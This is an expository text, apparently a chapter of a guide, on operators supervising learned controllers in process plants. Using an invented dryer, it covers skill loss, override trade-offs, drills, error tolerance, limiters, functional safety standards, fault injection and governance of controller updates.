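The first experiment also tested skill loss, because every student worked without an aid in the first and last blocks. Students who had kept carrying out the actions themselves got better at stabilising the system, while those whose aid had done it for them got slightly worse. None of the groups became worse at diagnosing faults. This is weak support for Bainbridge, but the students had relied on an aid for only two hours, and the researchers suspect that the effect would be larger over months or years.

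### Does more automation make failures worse?

The degree of automation rises as a system takes over more of a task, from collecting information to analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Many psychologists expect a higher degree of automation to help while the system works and to hurt more when it fails. They call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder.

Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues describe their 2014 meta-analysis of 18 studies in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. As expected, with more automation, routine performance improved and workload fell, but people had poorer situation awareness and performed worse when the automation failed.

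Manzey and colleagues describe pilots who dealt with icing on a simulated aircraft using one of two aids. One aid identified the kind of icing, and the other also recommended what to do. Pilots did better with either aid than with none when it was right, but worse when it was wrong. Wrong advice hurt performance more with the aid that gave recommendations, which pilots followed even when the feel of the aircraft contradicted it. Loft (2023), in *Automated decision aids*, reports a similar pattern in an air traffic control task, where people were more accurate than unaided workers when the aid was right and made more errors when it was wrong.

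Researchers dispute whether the lumberjack effect holds for working operators in real control rooms. *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019) tested it with expert operators in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear power plant. Software helped the crews run test procedures and automated more of the work in some conditions than in others. Crews did not handle failures significantly worse with more automation, and their situation awareness improved by the study's own measure. The researchers, Jamieson and Skraaning, concluded that the lumberjack model was of little use to designers of complex systems.

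Wickens and colleagues reply that the study tested a failure of the plant rather than of the automation. A valve stuck while the procedure software kept working, and software designed to help people manage faults might well help with that. In the invented dryer, a jammed feed screw would be the same kind of failure, whereas a bad setpoint from the learned controller would be a failure of the automation itself. They also point out that the study had only eight crews in each condition and did not measure routine performance. It tested situation awareness by asking operators which readings mattered, but asking for the readings' current values would have been a better test. The operators' own ratings did fit the lumberjack effect.

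These are good reasons to reject the broad conclusion, especially because the valve failure tested something else. However, Wickens and colleagues admit that their meta-analysis included few studies of real operators in complex settings, and they call the question open. Jamieson and Skraaning doubt, based on twenty years of realistic simulator studies of process control, that general models of this kind predict much. In *Impact of Automation*, Balfe tested experts in a complex simulation with three realistic levels of automation, and the results supported some of the laboratory findings. A plant should therefore treat the lumberjack effect as a risk to test for among its own operators.

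### When intervention makes things worse

A manager might conclude from the wrong diagnoses that operators should overrule the computer more often. But the students with an aid did better overall, even when the final fault is included. They were right almost every time on the first 18 faults, and 57% of them were right on the nineteenth:

with an aid: 18 × 1.00 + 0.57 = 18.6 correct out of 19

without an aid: 18 × 0.91 + 0.93 = 17.3 correct out of 19

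If the students had kept behaving this way, the aid would have had to be wrong about one fault in five before they were better off without it. This calculation treats all mistakes as equally bad. If the aid tends to fail on the rare faults that wreck equipment, a plant could lose more from one such mistake than it gains from a hundred routine diagnoses.

People can also make the results of good automation worse. *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids* (a different paper from Manzey and colleagues', with almost the same title) reports two experiments on time pressure in which a person and an aid together mostly did worse than the aid alone. An experiment in *Effects of trust, self-confidence, and feedback on the use of decision automation* suggests a reason. Participants were about as confident in their own judgement as in a system that was measurably better than they were.

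Some operators take over for reasons unrelated to accuracy. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present at night because the operators would otherwise switch the process to manual. She links this to how much skill matters to the people doing the job. Supervising a process is boring and carries a lot of responsibility, and it gives operators little chance to maintain skills they may need. Switching to manual may have reduced the plant's output, but it probably also kept the operators in practice.

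Whether overrides help depends on how often the automation is wrong. Suppose 2% of the setpoints chosen by the dryer's learned controller are bad. The operator overrides 70% of the bad ones, and she also overrides 5% of the good ones because they look odd to her. In 1,000 setpoints, or about ten shifts, there are 20 bad ones and 980 good ones:

bad setpoints corrected: 0.70 × 20 = 14

good setpoints replaced: 0.05 × 980 = 49

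She makes three and a half wrong overrides for every right one. Her overrides are still worthwhile if letting a bad setpoint through does more than three and a half times as much harm as replacing a good one. That is plausible for the dryer, where a needless override might waste a little gas for five minutes but a bad setpoint can scorch a load. The same operator would do more harm than good in a process where unnecessary changes are expensive.

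If the plant banned most overrides, it would lose the 14 good ones. *The ironies of human factors* (2025), a later response to Bainbridge, calls human variability an indispensable asset, without which few of the usual remedies would work. An operator who never does anything unexpected will never rescue a load that the controller would have lost. The plant would do better to find out which good setpoints look wrong to her and why. One chiller setpoint, for example, made sense only to someone who knew that two sensors disagreed.

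### What helps

Manual practice is the most direct remedy for skill loss. Bainbridge suggests letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in every shift, or using a simulator where manual control would be absurd. The students who kept their manual tasks improved at them, which is modest evidence that practice helps. A dryer operator could set the temperature and feed rate herself for half an hour in the afternoon while the process is steady. That would keep up her basic skill but not prepare her for a jammed screw or a load with 42% moisture.

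Simulator drills can cover those upsets. According to Bainbridge, a very primitive simulator is enough to teach the basic behaviour of a process, and only fast, accurate reactions require a highly realistic one. To teach operators to recognise a fault from the way readings change, a simulator has to reproduce those changes, which still pictures of the control panel can't do. Trainers can't simulate a fault that nobody has thought of, but they can use faults the trainee doesn't know, so that she practises working out a cause instead of recalling a procedure.

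Injected failures are faults that trainers introduce on purpose, in this case in the automation. The second experiment by Manzey and colleagues tested them fairly directly. Half of the students saw the aid make a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. All the students then saw either five or twenty correct diagnoses before a final wrong one. The table shows how many in each group of 22 followed that final diagnosis.

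| | After 5 correct diagnoses | After 20 correct diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| No earlier failure | 6 | 3 |
| One earlier failure | 0 | 2 |

Overall, 20% of the students who had not seen the aid fail earlier followed its wrong diagnosis, compared with 4.5% of those who had. Seeing an early failure also made students check more carefully. Those who had seen one opened 97% of the necessary readings, compared with 92% for the others, and they kept this up even as their trust in the aid recovered.

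However, almost all of the benefit in the table is in the groups that saw only five correct diagnoses. After twenty, the comparison was three students against two. These numbers are too small to show that the protection wears off, but a plant can't assume from them that one bad experience in training will still help an operator a year later. A plant that uses injected failures should therefore repeat them.

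A plant should also keep staged failures out of live production. Bainbridge warns against artificially raising the computer's failure rate to keep people alert, because they will stop trusting the system. The experiments on variable reliability don't justify it either, since a plant would have to make its software worse to get the same effect. In a simulator, operators can see the controller fail without spoiling any granules or wondering whether a live setpoint is deliberately wrong.

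Variable task allocation moves a task back and forth between person and machine. In another experiment in the 1992 report, Parasuraman and colleagues had 24 young adults do a task by hand for ten minutes, leave it to software for ten and then take it back, four times over. The participants showed no lasting loss when they returned to manual control. Automating one task helped them with some of their other tasks, though less as they became more practised. But they were poor at supervising the automated task, and afterwards reported only 25 to 50% of the small deviations the researchers had put into it. The study did not test a process that stays automatic for months, which is the case Bainbridge worried about.

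Another approach is to have operators make their own judgement before they see the computer's. In the experiments on time pressure, an aid reduced the harm done by hurry only if its advice came after the person's own assessment. This approach may also help because, as Bainbridge argues, people who simply follow advice get no practice in thinking for themselves. But she also describes a study in which computer help made performance worse, because the operators still made the decisions themselves and then had to check the computer as well.

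For the dryer, that rules out having the operator estimate each of the controller's 96 setpoints in a shift before she sees it. For an unusual alarm, if there is time, she could reasonably write down the likely cause before opening the software's suggestion, then investigate further if the two disagree.

Giving the operator less to do may be the most effective change. People caught failures very well when monitoring was their only task, at least in half-hour sessions with frequent failures. A plant can't staff every unit that way, but it can relieve an operator of other units while a controller is new or a load is near the limit of the tested range.

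### How a plant can measure its own operators

A plant can use drills to measure how many bad setpoints its own operators would catch, which can't be determined from the results of students in a simulated space capsule. The drills also need to include cases in which the automation is right, because otherwise an operator who overrides everything would get a perfect score.

Suppose the dryer's plant gives each of its twelve operators five cases in a simulator. Of the 60 cases, 20 have a bad setpoint and 40 have a good one. An override that comes too late to save the load counts as no override.

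| | Operator overrides in time | Operator leaves it alone |
|---|---|---|
| Bad setpoint (20 cases) | 14 | 6 |
| Good setpoint (40 cases) | 2 | 38 |

The detection rate is 14 out of 20, or 70%, and the rate of wrong overrides is 2 out of 40, or 5%. Both rates are the same as in the earlier example of 1,000 real setpoints. But 14 of the 16 overrides in the drills were right, or 88%, compared with only 14 of 63, or 22%, in that example. The share is lower in production because bad setpoints are much rarer there. Managers who compared the two shares could easily conclude, wrongly, that their operators had become careless.

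Twenty bad setpoints are also a small sample. With 14 caught, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 46% to 88%. Even if operators caught all 20, they might still miss a fair share of bad setpoints. If they miss a share m, their chance of catching 20 in a row is (1 − m)²⁰, which is still 5% when m is 14%. To be equally sure that they miss fewer than 5%, the plant would need 59 catches in a row. Pooling results across operators reaches such numbers faster, but it can hide one person who misses nearly everything.

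The plant should also record how long each detection takes, because the time budget depends on the slowest ones as well as the average.

Manzey and colleagues' measures would show why an operator missed a fault. The simulator can log which of the necessary readings she opened and how long she spent on each. Trainers can also pause the drill after her decision, hide the screen and ask her what the readings were. If she never opened the outlet moisture reading, the display or her training may need work. If she opened it but remembers 8% when it was 3%, telling her to check more carefully will probably not help.

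Drills will tend to overstate how reliably operators catch failures, because people in a simulator expect something to go wrong. The plant can reduce this bias by including long uneventful stretches, running some drills at night, and giving the operator the other units she usually looks after.

Logs from real production help show how reliably operators catch failures, but it is hard to tell afterwards whether an override was needed. If an operator lowers the temperature and the granules come out fine, they might have been fine anyway. Engineers can replay the readings in a simulator with the controller's original setpoint, or they can judge her decision from the readings she had at the time, without knowing how the load turned out. Failures she missed don't appear in an override log. To find them, the plant has to go through its spoiled loads and check whether anything on the screen gave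 her a reason to step in.

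## How is tolerance of errors designed and tested?

Even well-trained operators miss some bad setpoints and make mistakes of their own, so designers try to keep a single error from doing much harm. They call this error tolerance, and they use the term for human mistakes, broken parts and bad decisions by a learned model. Equipment that copes well with one of these can cope badly with the other two.

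### Typing errors, broken sensors and bad decisions

A use error is something a user does, or fails to do, that produces a result the user or designer did not intend. The dryer operator makes one if she types 190 °C instead of 160 °C. The usability standard ISO 9241-110, which ISO reviewed and confirmed in 2025, has a principle called "use error robustness". ISO groups the recommendations under this principle into avoiding use errors, tolerating them and recovering from them.

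Functional safety is the part of a plant's safety that depends on protective equipment working correctly, and its traditional concern is broken parts. Its basic standard is IEC 61508. Engineers distinguish random hardware failures, such as a worn-out relay, from systematic failures, which are caused by a flaw in the design or procedures and recur until somebody changes the design or procedure. In 2024, ISO and IEC published a technical report on AI and functional safety, ISO/IEC TR 5469, which the Bureau of Indian Standards adopted unchanged as *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024).

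A learned model can make a bad decision even when every part works and nobody has made a mistake. Suppose a dry load follows a wet one in the invented dryer, and the learned controller chooses 176 °C. That is far too hot for the dry load, but a technician would find nothing to repair.

The table shows what three design measures would do about these errors.

| Measure on the dryer (invented) | Operator types 190 °C for 160 °C | One moisture sensor sticks | Model chooses 176 °C for a dry load |
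|---|---|---|---|
| The entry field refuses values above 180 °C | Caught | Missed | Missed |
| The software uses the middle reading of three moisture sensors | Missed | Caught | Missed |
| A limit on the model's commands falls when the feed is dry | Missed | Missed | Caught |

A neural network can likewise tolerate faults in the chip it runs on, yet give a wrong answer when the chip works correctly. Deep networks are not very vulnerable to random changes in the bits that hardware stores, according to studies cited in TR 5469. But a tiny, carefully chosen change to a network's input can alter its output drastically.

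### Catching a wrong entry

The easiest way to deal with typing errors is to make wrong entries impossible. The dryer's temperature field can reject anything above 180 °C, the top of the tested range. That limit blocks 190 °C, but it doesn't stop an operator who meant 160 °C from entering 180 °C. Buttons that change the setpoint in 2 °C steps would prevent that mistake too, because she would have to be ten presses off. The field should be less strict about low values, because an operator with an overheating load may have good reason to enter 120 °C, even though nobody has tested the learned controller there.

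A plausibility check compares an entry with other information. The dryer's scope statement allows air above 170 °C only when feed moisture is above 28%. The software can therefore flag an entry of 178 °C when feed moisture is 23%, even though 178 °C is within the permitted range.

Software can check sensors in a similar way, by comparing their readings with a mathematical model of the process. Engineers call this analytical redundancy. On the dryer, it could expose the crusted outlet sensor that goes on reading 8% while the product dries out to 3%. Drying removes water but no solids, so the weight of the product depends on how dry it is. If 3 tonnes of granules arrive per hour with 29% moisture, then:

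dry solids = 3 × 0.71 = 2.13 tonnes per hour

product at 8% moisture = 2.13 / 0.92 = 2.32 tonnes per hour

product at 3% moisture = 2.13 / 0.97 = 2.20 tonnes per hour

A belt scale at the outlet would show about 5% less product than the moisture reading implies. An error of one percentage point in the feed moisture would shift the expected weight by only 1.4%, so the software could distinguish the fault from such an error. The plant would have to buy the scale, but would no longer need the daily laboratory sample to find the fault.

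Confirmation questions are the most common protection against use errors, and designers easily overuse them. Suppose one temperature entry in 200 contains a typing error. If the software asks "Are you sure?" after every entry, the correct answer is yes 199 times out of 200. The operator is likely to start answering yes out of habit, just as she can log readings without noticing them.

Now suppose the software asks for confirmation only when the new value differs from the old one by more than 15 °C, which is true of 1% of correct entries and half of the wrong ones. In 200 entries, it asks about an average of two correct ones and 0.5 wrong ones. One question in five then concerns a real mistake, which gives the operator a reason to read it, but half of the typing errors pass without a question. A question such as "Raise the air from 160 to 190 °C? This load scorches at 186 °C" also gives her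 specific values to check, which "Are you sure?" does not.

Undoing a wrong entry can't save granules that have already scorched, so undo works best if entries take effect slowly. If the software raises the air temperature by at most 2 °C a minute, going from 160 °C to 186 °C takes at least thirteen minutes, and the operator has most of that time to notice her mistake and cancel it. The software should limit only the rate of heating, because an operator who lowers the setpoint may be trying to save the load.

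### Limits on what the model may command

None of these measures applies to the learned controller, because it makes no typing errors and a confirmation prompt would not stop it from sending a wrong command. Designers instead put conventional software, called a limiter, between the model and the equipment to pass on only commands within a safe range. According to TR 5469, engineers sometimes call this arrangement a safety cage. A technical report on machinery safety by ISO (2021) covers machine learning only if it is designed to act within specific limits, and excludes applications that act beyond them with unpredictable effects.

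The limit is hard to set because a strict one can remove much of the benefit of using a model. If the limiter never allowed more than 150 °C, the dryer would rarely scorch anything, but the model would run it at 150 °C most of the time, which the plant could do without a model. TR 5469 warns of this problem. A limit that varies with feed moisture lets the model use a wider range of temperatures, but it depends on a moisture reading.

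A limit on commands also ignores what the process is already doing. Suppose a load scorches at 186 °C, and the air keeps warming at its present rate for four minutes after the software cuts the gas. The load is safe only while:

air temperature + 4 × warming per minute ≤ 186

If the temperature is rising at 2 °C a minute, the software has to cut the gas by the time it reaches 178 °C. At 3 °C a minute the threshold is 174 °C, and at 1 °C a minute it is 182 °C. A fixed limit of 180 °C would be too late in the first two cases and needlessly strict in the third. Control engineers generalise this with barrier functions, which define a region that the process can't leave as long as a conventional controller responds in time. These regions tend to be conservative because they have to allow for the worst permitted command.

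Automation can still be useful with limits. The agents in *Narrow and Deep* usually reached their targets even though the safety layer blocked many of their commands. But their success doesn't show how many harmful commands the layer let through.

### Why the safety system stays separate

IEC 61508 ranks the ways of reducing risk from strongest to weakest: safe design, guards and protective devices, and information for users. For the dryer, safe design could mean a burner too small to heat the air to a dangerous temperature at normal airflow. The cut-off at 200 °C is a protective device, and a warning in the manual is information for users.

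The cut-off has its own sensor and valve, but the learned controller still affects how often the dryer needs it. Suppose the cut-off fails on one occasion in 100 when the air reaches 200 °C. With a good controller, the air gets that hot once in 20 years:

0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005 failures a year, or one in 2,000 years

With a poor controller, it gets that hot every year:

1 × 0.01 = 0.01 failures a year, or one in 100 years

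The same cut-off leaves twenty times the risk of fire. TR 5469 accounts for this in an example of classifying AI by its role.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | On the dryer (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Belongs to a safety-related system and can make its decisions automatically | A network decides when to cut the burner |
| A2 | Belongs to a safety-related system but makes no automatic decisions | A network looks for wear in the cut-off's sensor |
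| B1 and B2 | Helps engineers only while they develop the safety-related system | A network searches for a good cut-off temperature |
| C | Stands outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly | The learned controller affects how often the air reaches 200 °C |
| D | Stands outside the safety function and cannot affect it | A network on a separate computer forecasts gas bills |

The classification also sorts AI technology into three classes. Class I is AI that engineers can develop and review fully under existing safety standards. Class II needs additional methods. For Class III, there were no known methods that would reduce the risk enough when the report was written, so the report describes a way to use such technology only at level D. One product can contain several classes. For example, the software libraries under a neural network may be Class I, while the trained network is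 more likely to be Class II or III.

A learned network is difficult to certify for the dryer's cut-off because an assessor needs a specification to check it against. For a conventional cut-off, an engineer writes "close the gas valve at 200 °C", and the assessor traces that rule to a piece of code and a test. For a learned network, the training data largely replace the written specification, and no single record in the data contains the rule.

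It is also hard to improve one part of a network's behaviour without affecting the rest. If engineers add examples of wet loads to the training data, the network may also handle dry loads differently, so their earlier test results may no longer hold. Ordinary code partly follows the structure of the problem, and testers can check it branch by branch, but a network has no branch for a jammed feed screw that they could test. Even a well-tested network can become less reliable when the season or a sensor changes.

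*Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) addresses this with *AMLAS-RL*, a method for reinforcement learning that uses an assurance case, a structured argument linking each safety claim to evidence. According to the method it builds on, such arguments are meaningful only in the context of the whole system. For road vehicles, *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) puts a monitor around the opaque model, so that an assessor can verify the monitor even if nobody can verify the model. TR 5469 offers a simpler option when engineers can't establish what the right output would be. They can redesign the equipment so that a conventional part handles the risk and the model moves to level C. The dryer is set up this way, and it is the sensible choice wherever a simple device can make the process safe.

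Some machines have no such device. A humanoid robot that loses power can fall over, so stopping it safely requires the software that keeps it balanced. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) therefore describes a design that puts the safety electronics on the robot and connects them directly to the balancing software. It also notes that no dedicated industrial standard covers the steps from the stop command to the robot standing still. If the balancing software is a learned model, the protective stop depends on a model whose errors it should protect people from.

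TR 5469 describes methods but imposes no requirements. General functional safety standards do not comprehensively address AI, which makes AI hard for industries to adopt, according to a proposal for further work on the website of BSI, the British standards body. ISO and IEC are preparing a three-part technical specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440. DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, a German project notice, explains that the first part will contain requirements for use alongside existing safety standards. BSI's *New Work Item Proposal* covers another part, which will give guidance. The last part, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, will give examples. Comments on its draft closed on 11 April 2026.

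### Breaking things on purpose

Engineers test tolerance of component faults by injecting them. For example, they make a moisture reading freeze, drift, jump or arrive late, and watch what the dryer does. TR 5469 encourages this in simulation, where testers can combine faults that would be unsafe to combine in a plant, and always know the true state of the process. It also calls for testing the simulator first, for example by running the same scenarios on real equipment. Physical tests reveal hardware delays and faults that spread between parts, which simulators often leave out. Engineers who relied on simulation alone could badly overestimate a plant's protection, as Blakely's comparison of detectors on a simulator and a real sodium loop showed.

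Testers corrupt the model's inputs to find wrong decisions, for example by adding noise, swapping two channels or replaying old data. They also make small changes that should hardly matter. If feed moisture of 27.0% leads the dryer's controller to choose 162 °C, then 27.2% should lead to nearly the same temperature. A jump to 175 °C would mean that ordinary sensor noise could scorch a load. For the test data as a whole, TR 5469 suggests starting from the plant's list of hazards. Testers check that the data include each hazard and its reasonable variations, with enough varied examples of each, and that the model's results stay stable within a group. For the dryer, one wet load on a mild afternoon would not adequately test wet loads.

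Use-error trials need real operators doing their normal work, including interruptions. In *HCI in Italy* (1996), Rizzo, Parlangeli and colleagues accept that no design can stop people from making errors, and ask designers to make errors rarer, easier to detect and easier to recover from. A trial on the dryer can measure all three aims. An observer counts wrong entries, records which ones the operator notices without help, and times each correction.

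Small trials find only common errors. If each operator has a 10% chance of making a particular mistake, the chance that at least one of twelve operators makes it is:

1 − 0.9¹² = 72%

For a mistake with a 1% chance, the chance of seeing it during a trial is only 11%. Testers can get around this by planting the error. For example, they set a dryer to 180 °C instead of 160 °C, tell the operator that a colleague has just handed it over to her, and see whether she finds the error. This doesn't measure how often people make the mistake, but it shows a great deal about what happens afterwards.

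Testers also need to record how long the dryer takes to recover and how much damage the error does, because a design can do well on one measure and badly on the other. Suppose a moisture sensor fails. One design switches to the fallback controller and makes good product again after 25 minutes, but spoils half a tonne in the meantime. Another stops the feed, empties the dryer in a controlled way and needs two hours to restart, but spoils nothing. A plant drying cheap fertiliser would probably choose the fallback, and one drying an expensive drug ingredient would probably choose the stop.

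### Forty wrong setpoints

Most bad setpoints only waste gas or leave the granules a little damp. Suppose that 40 of those the dryer's learned controller chooses in a year are bad enough to scorch a load. The operator misses 10% of these, and a limiter misses 1%. If their misses are unrelated, the number that get past both is:

40 × 0.10 × 0.01 = 0.04 a year

That is one scorched load in 25 years, even though the operator and the limiter are each far from perfect. This is why plants add layers of protection.

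But suppose the limiter allows air above 170 °C only when the feed moisture reading is above 28%, and the operator judges setpoints by the same reading. Dirt on the sensor makes it read 32% when the granules are at 23%. The controller chooses 176 °C and the limiter allows it. The operator sees hot air and wet feed, as she would expect when the system is working properly. The safety system does nothing either, because the air is well below 200 °C.

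If 5% of the 40 errors come from this sensor, and both the operator and the limiter always miss them, the sum becomes:

errors from the shared sensor: 40 × 0.05 = 2

all other errors: 38 × 0.10 × 0.01 = 0.038

About two loads a year now scorch, or fifty times as many as before. The obvious improvements barely help.

| Change to the dryer | Scorched loads a year |
|---|---|
| No change | 2.04 |
| The operator misses 1% instead of 10% | 2.00 |
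| The limiter misses 0.1% instead of 1% | 2.00 |
| The shared sensor causes 1% of the errors instead of 5% | 0.44 |
| The limiter gets its own sensor and misses 1% of all errors | 0.06 |

A second sensor would prevent almost all of the losses here, while money spent on operator training or a better limiter would be wasted. The second sensor has to be different enough from the first, because two identical sensors in the same dust will both get dirty, and a technician who calibrates both against the same faulty sample will make both wrong. A thermometer in the exhaust air would be a better choice. Evaporating water cools the air, so wet granules give cooler exhaust than dry ones, and hot exhaust would contradict a reading of 32%.

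For learned components, TR 5469 recommends diversity in development teams, training data, hardware and types of AI, as well as in sensors. A second network trained on the same records as the first may well make the same mistakes, so agreement between the two is poor evidence that a setpoint is right.

Layers can also fail together even if they share no parts. Suppose the operator catches 36 of the 40 errors because they are obvious and misses the other four because they are subtle. She still misses 10% on average. If the limiter's misses, which average 0.4 a year, all fall among those four subtle errors, then 0.4 loads a year scorch, ten times the original estimate.

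To show with 95% confidence that the operator and the limiter together miss fewer than one error in 1,000, a plant would need them to catch 2,995 errors in a row. At 20 bad setpoints per round of drills, that would take 150 rounds, which is impractical. It is much quicker to list everything the layers share, such as sensors, power supplies, network cables and maintenance staff, and inject a fault in each. On the dryer's simulator, the first test would be to feed in a false moisture reading of 32% and see whether anything stops the controller from choosing 176 °C.

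## How is a system that adapts evaluated, and who decides on its changes?

A fault test on the dryer's simulator is evidence only about the version of the controller that was tested. If engineers retrain the controller a week later, it may respond differently to the same false moisture reading, so somebody has to decide which tests to repeat. The plant can't keep the same controller indefinitely, because suppliers, seasons and equipment change, and the controller gradually becomes less suited to them.

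### What a system can adapt to

Most adaptation in a process plant is to the process itself. When wetter granules reach the invented dryer, the learned controller raises the air temperature. Its rules stay fixed while it does this, so the same readings would produce the same setpoint next month. A controller that goes on learning during production is different, because its rules change too. Readings that led to 164 °C in March may lead to 170 °C in April. (EU machinery law has a related term, "self-evolving behaviour", but no definition of it.)

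Engineers can measure how well a controller adapts to the process by disturbing the process and adding up the error over time. Suppose feed moisture jumps from 25 to 31%. Under the simple fallback controller, the product is on average 0.8 percentage points too damp for 40 minutes, a total of 32 point-minutes. Under the learned controller, it is on average 0.5 points too damp for 20 minutes, a total of 10 point-minutes. The test should also include false disturbances, because a controller that reacts quickly to a real change in moisture may react just as quickly to a false reading from a dirty sensor.

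A system can also adapt to the individual worker. The dryer's software might give a new operator longer explanations, or warn an operator earlier if she usually needs more time. This is harder on shared equipment. If the software stops showing early warnings because the day operator dismisses them, the night operator may miss one she needed. Herrmann makes a similar point with an office coffee machine whose knob adds water for a single cup, so the next person can rely on getting the usual amount. The settings that the dryer's software has learned for one operator should likewise end when she hands over the shift. The plant should also look at each operator's results separately, since an average can hide the fact that two of them do worse with the adapted screen.

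### Who adapts to whom

When results improve after some months with a new system, the workers may have adapted rather than the system. The German sociologist Norbert Huchler distinguishes assimilative adaptivity, which fits the world to the system's logic, from complementary adaptivity, which fits the system to the worker. A dryer shows assimilative adaptivity if it performs better because staff now turn away every unusual load. It shows complementary adaptivity if its software learns to warn the operator earlier when she is busy with another unit.

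A plant can separate the effect of new software from the effect of a new work routine by testing both the old and new software with each routine. Suppose the new routine has operators send back loads wetter than 35% and enter extra product data before each load. The table gives the share of product spoiled (all figures invented).

| | Old routine | New routine |
|---|---|---|
| Old software | 4.0% | 2.3% |
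| New software | 3.8% | 2.0% |

Of the fall from 4% to 2%, the software accounts for 0.2 or 0.3 percentage points. The other 1.7 or 1.8 came from the routine, that is, from people changing their work to suit the machine. In a simple before-and-after comparison, the software would get credit for the whole fall.

Fitting people to the machine is sometimes justified. A painted boundary around a robot does this, and it prevents injuries. But an evaluation should count the extra work, including additional entries, refused loads and trips to the warehouse, along with the spoiled product. Workarounds are a useful measure of complementary adaptivity. If operators have been entering a false product code to make the dryer run cooler, and they stop once the software offers a visible temperature cap, the system fits their work better than before.

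### Shifting tasks during work

In adaptive automation, the division of tasks between person and machine changes during the work. *Adaptive Automation* (Bernabei and Costantino, 2024) reviewed 181 documents and found that researchers use the term inconsistently. The review sorts systems by who has the authority to start a change. The person has it in adaptable automation, the machine has it in adaptive automation in the narrow sense, and in hybrid automation the authority varies.

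Suppose the dryer operator is setting the feed rate by hand when three alarms arrive from other units. With adaptable automation, she can hand the feed rate to the learned controller, but she has to remember to do so when she is busiest. With adaptive automation, the software takes over the feed rate when it detects that she is overloaded. It might detect this from how slowly she answers alarms, and researchers have also studied physiological triggers. The takeover leaves her with one task fewer, but if she misses the notice, she may still believe the feed rate is in manual. A hybrid system could offer to take over and do so by itself only if she doesn't answer and the dryer's load is at risk.

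Bernabei and Costantino report that in experiments comparing the first two arrangements, people had less workload, fatigue and anxiety and more confidence when they started the shifts themselves. In other experiments, hybrid automation led to better performance and lower mental and physical workload than either alternative. Their review also cites considerable scepticism about whether adaptable automation suits highly complex and critical work, where a person may have no attention to spare for reallocating tasks.

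This evidence only weakly supports using adaptive automation in a factory. Bernabei and Costantino consider the experiments hard to replicate in industry, partly because some of them limited how long a task could stay automated. Aviation and the car industry use adaptive automation successfully, but the review found few concrete applications in manufacturing.

If software takes over the feed rate for 30% of a shift and the operator misses fewer alarms, the reason might be the lighter workload alone. To test whether the timing also matters, the plant would have to compare these shifts with others in which the software takes over for the same share of the time, but at random moments. The plant would have evidence that the software's timing helps only if operators missed fewer alarms in the first set of shifts.

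### When an operator's expectations expire

An operator learns what her equipment normally does. After a year with the dryer, she may know that the controller lowers the air temperature by about 4 °C when a slightly drier load arrives, so she looks for a fault if it drops by 10 °C. If an update to the controller makes drops of 10 °C routine, what she has learned will mislead her from that day on, even though her screen may look the same.

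In Yokogawa's interview with staff at the ENEOS Materials plant, one of them recalls that operators phoned several times during the 35-day test to ask whether they could stop the AI running the distillation column. It was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of, which made them a little nervous at first. The company says the column was running well, so stopping the AI would probably have been a mistake. The staff report that operators are now comfortable with it and even learn from its unusual moves.

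In an earlier example, the dryer operator overrode 14 bad setpoints in 1,000 and also 49 good ones that looked odd to her. If an update triples the number of good setpoints that look odd, she makes 147 needless overrides. She may then decide that odd setpoints are normal and stop questioning them, in which case she will also accept some of the 14 bad ones she used to override.

A controller that learns continuously makes this worse, because there is no single day to warn her about. So plants should normally use frozen versions. Engineers can train a new model in the background as often as they like, but the one that runs the dryer stays the same until people decide to replace it.

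### From repeated interventions to a lasting change

Operators' interventions are one of the best sources of information about what needs changing. Herrmann's rule is that a rare intervention requires no change to the system, while frequent interventions of a similar kind call for a permanent adjustment, or reconfiguration. For example, if a driver once stops her parking assistant from rolling over the roots of an unprotected tree, her intervention is enough. If she parks beside that tree every day, the assistant should be reconfigured to avoid the roots.

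To apply the rule, a plant has to compare how often operators intervened with how often they could have. Suppose operators capped the dryer's air at 160 °C for 18 of last month's 216 loads, or 8%, and 15 of those 18 were among the 16 loads from a new supplier. The plant would find that pattern only by sorting the loads by supplier, because the overall rate looks unremarkable.

The next step is to locate the problem. Herrmann distinguishes deficits in the sensors, the interpretation of data, the decision and its execution, because each needs a different remedy. If the new supplier's granules have a coating that scorches easily, and no sensor detects coatings, retraining the controller on the same readings will achieve little. A permanent 160 °C limit for that supplier would solve the problem without changing the model.

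Software can help by pointing out patterns in the interventions, and Herrmann suggests that it could also propose changes or use recorded interventions as training examples. Training on interventions needs care because operators sometimes override good setpoints. The dryer's operator overrode 63 of 1,000 setpoints, and 49 of those 63 were good. If engineers treated every override as a correction, 78% of the new training examples would teach the controller to replace a good setpoint.

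Herrmann leaves the final decision to people and wants those who intervene often to help make it. They can explain what they saw, which may not be in the log. Users can make small adjustments themselves and pass larger ones to technical experts. For the dryer, the adjustments could be divided like this (all entries are invented).

| Change | Who decides | Evidence required |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent 160 °C limit for one supplier | Process engineer and an operator | Intervention log and five trial loads |
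| Retrained controller with the same inputs and limits | Process engineer and operators from each shift | Past cases, shadow mode and a supervised trial |
| Higher maximum air temperature | The same people and the safety engineer | All of the above, plus new fault-injection tests |

The plant also needs to keep its software supplier from bypassing these decisions. If the supplier can update the controller over the internet, a new version may already be running before the process engineer approves it.

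### Past cases and shadow mode

Suppose the engineers retrain the dryer's controller on the past year's data to save gas. They freeze the result as version 8 and record which data they used and which limits apply. Version 7 keeps running the dryer.

Replaying past cases is the quickest test. Engineers feed version 8 the readings from old loads, including the ones that went wrong, and compare its setpoints with those that would have been right. In a small-scale example from Herrmann, a plant operator who thinks a pump's pressure fluctuations are still tolerable raises the warning threshold, then checks whether the warning would still have appeared in old cases where it was correct. The same check on the dryer would show whether version 8 saves gas by underheating wet loads. The cases need to come from outside the training data, since a model can do well on cases it was trained on simply by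 having learned them.

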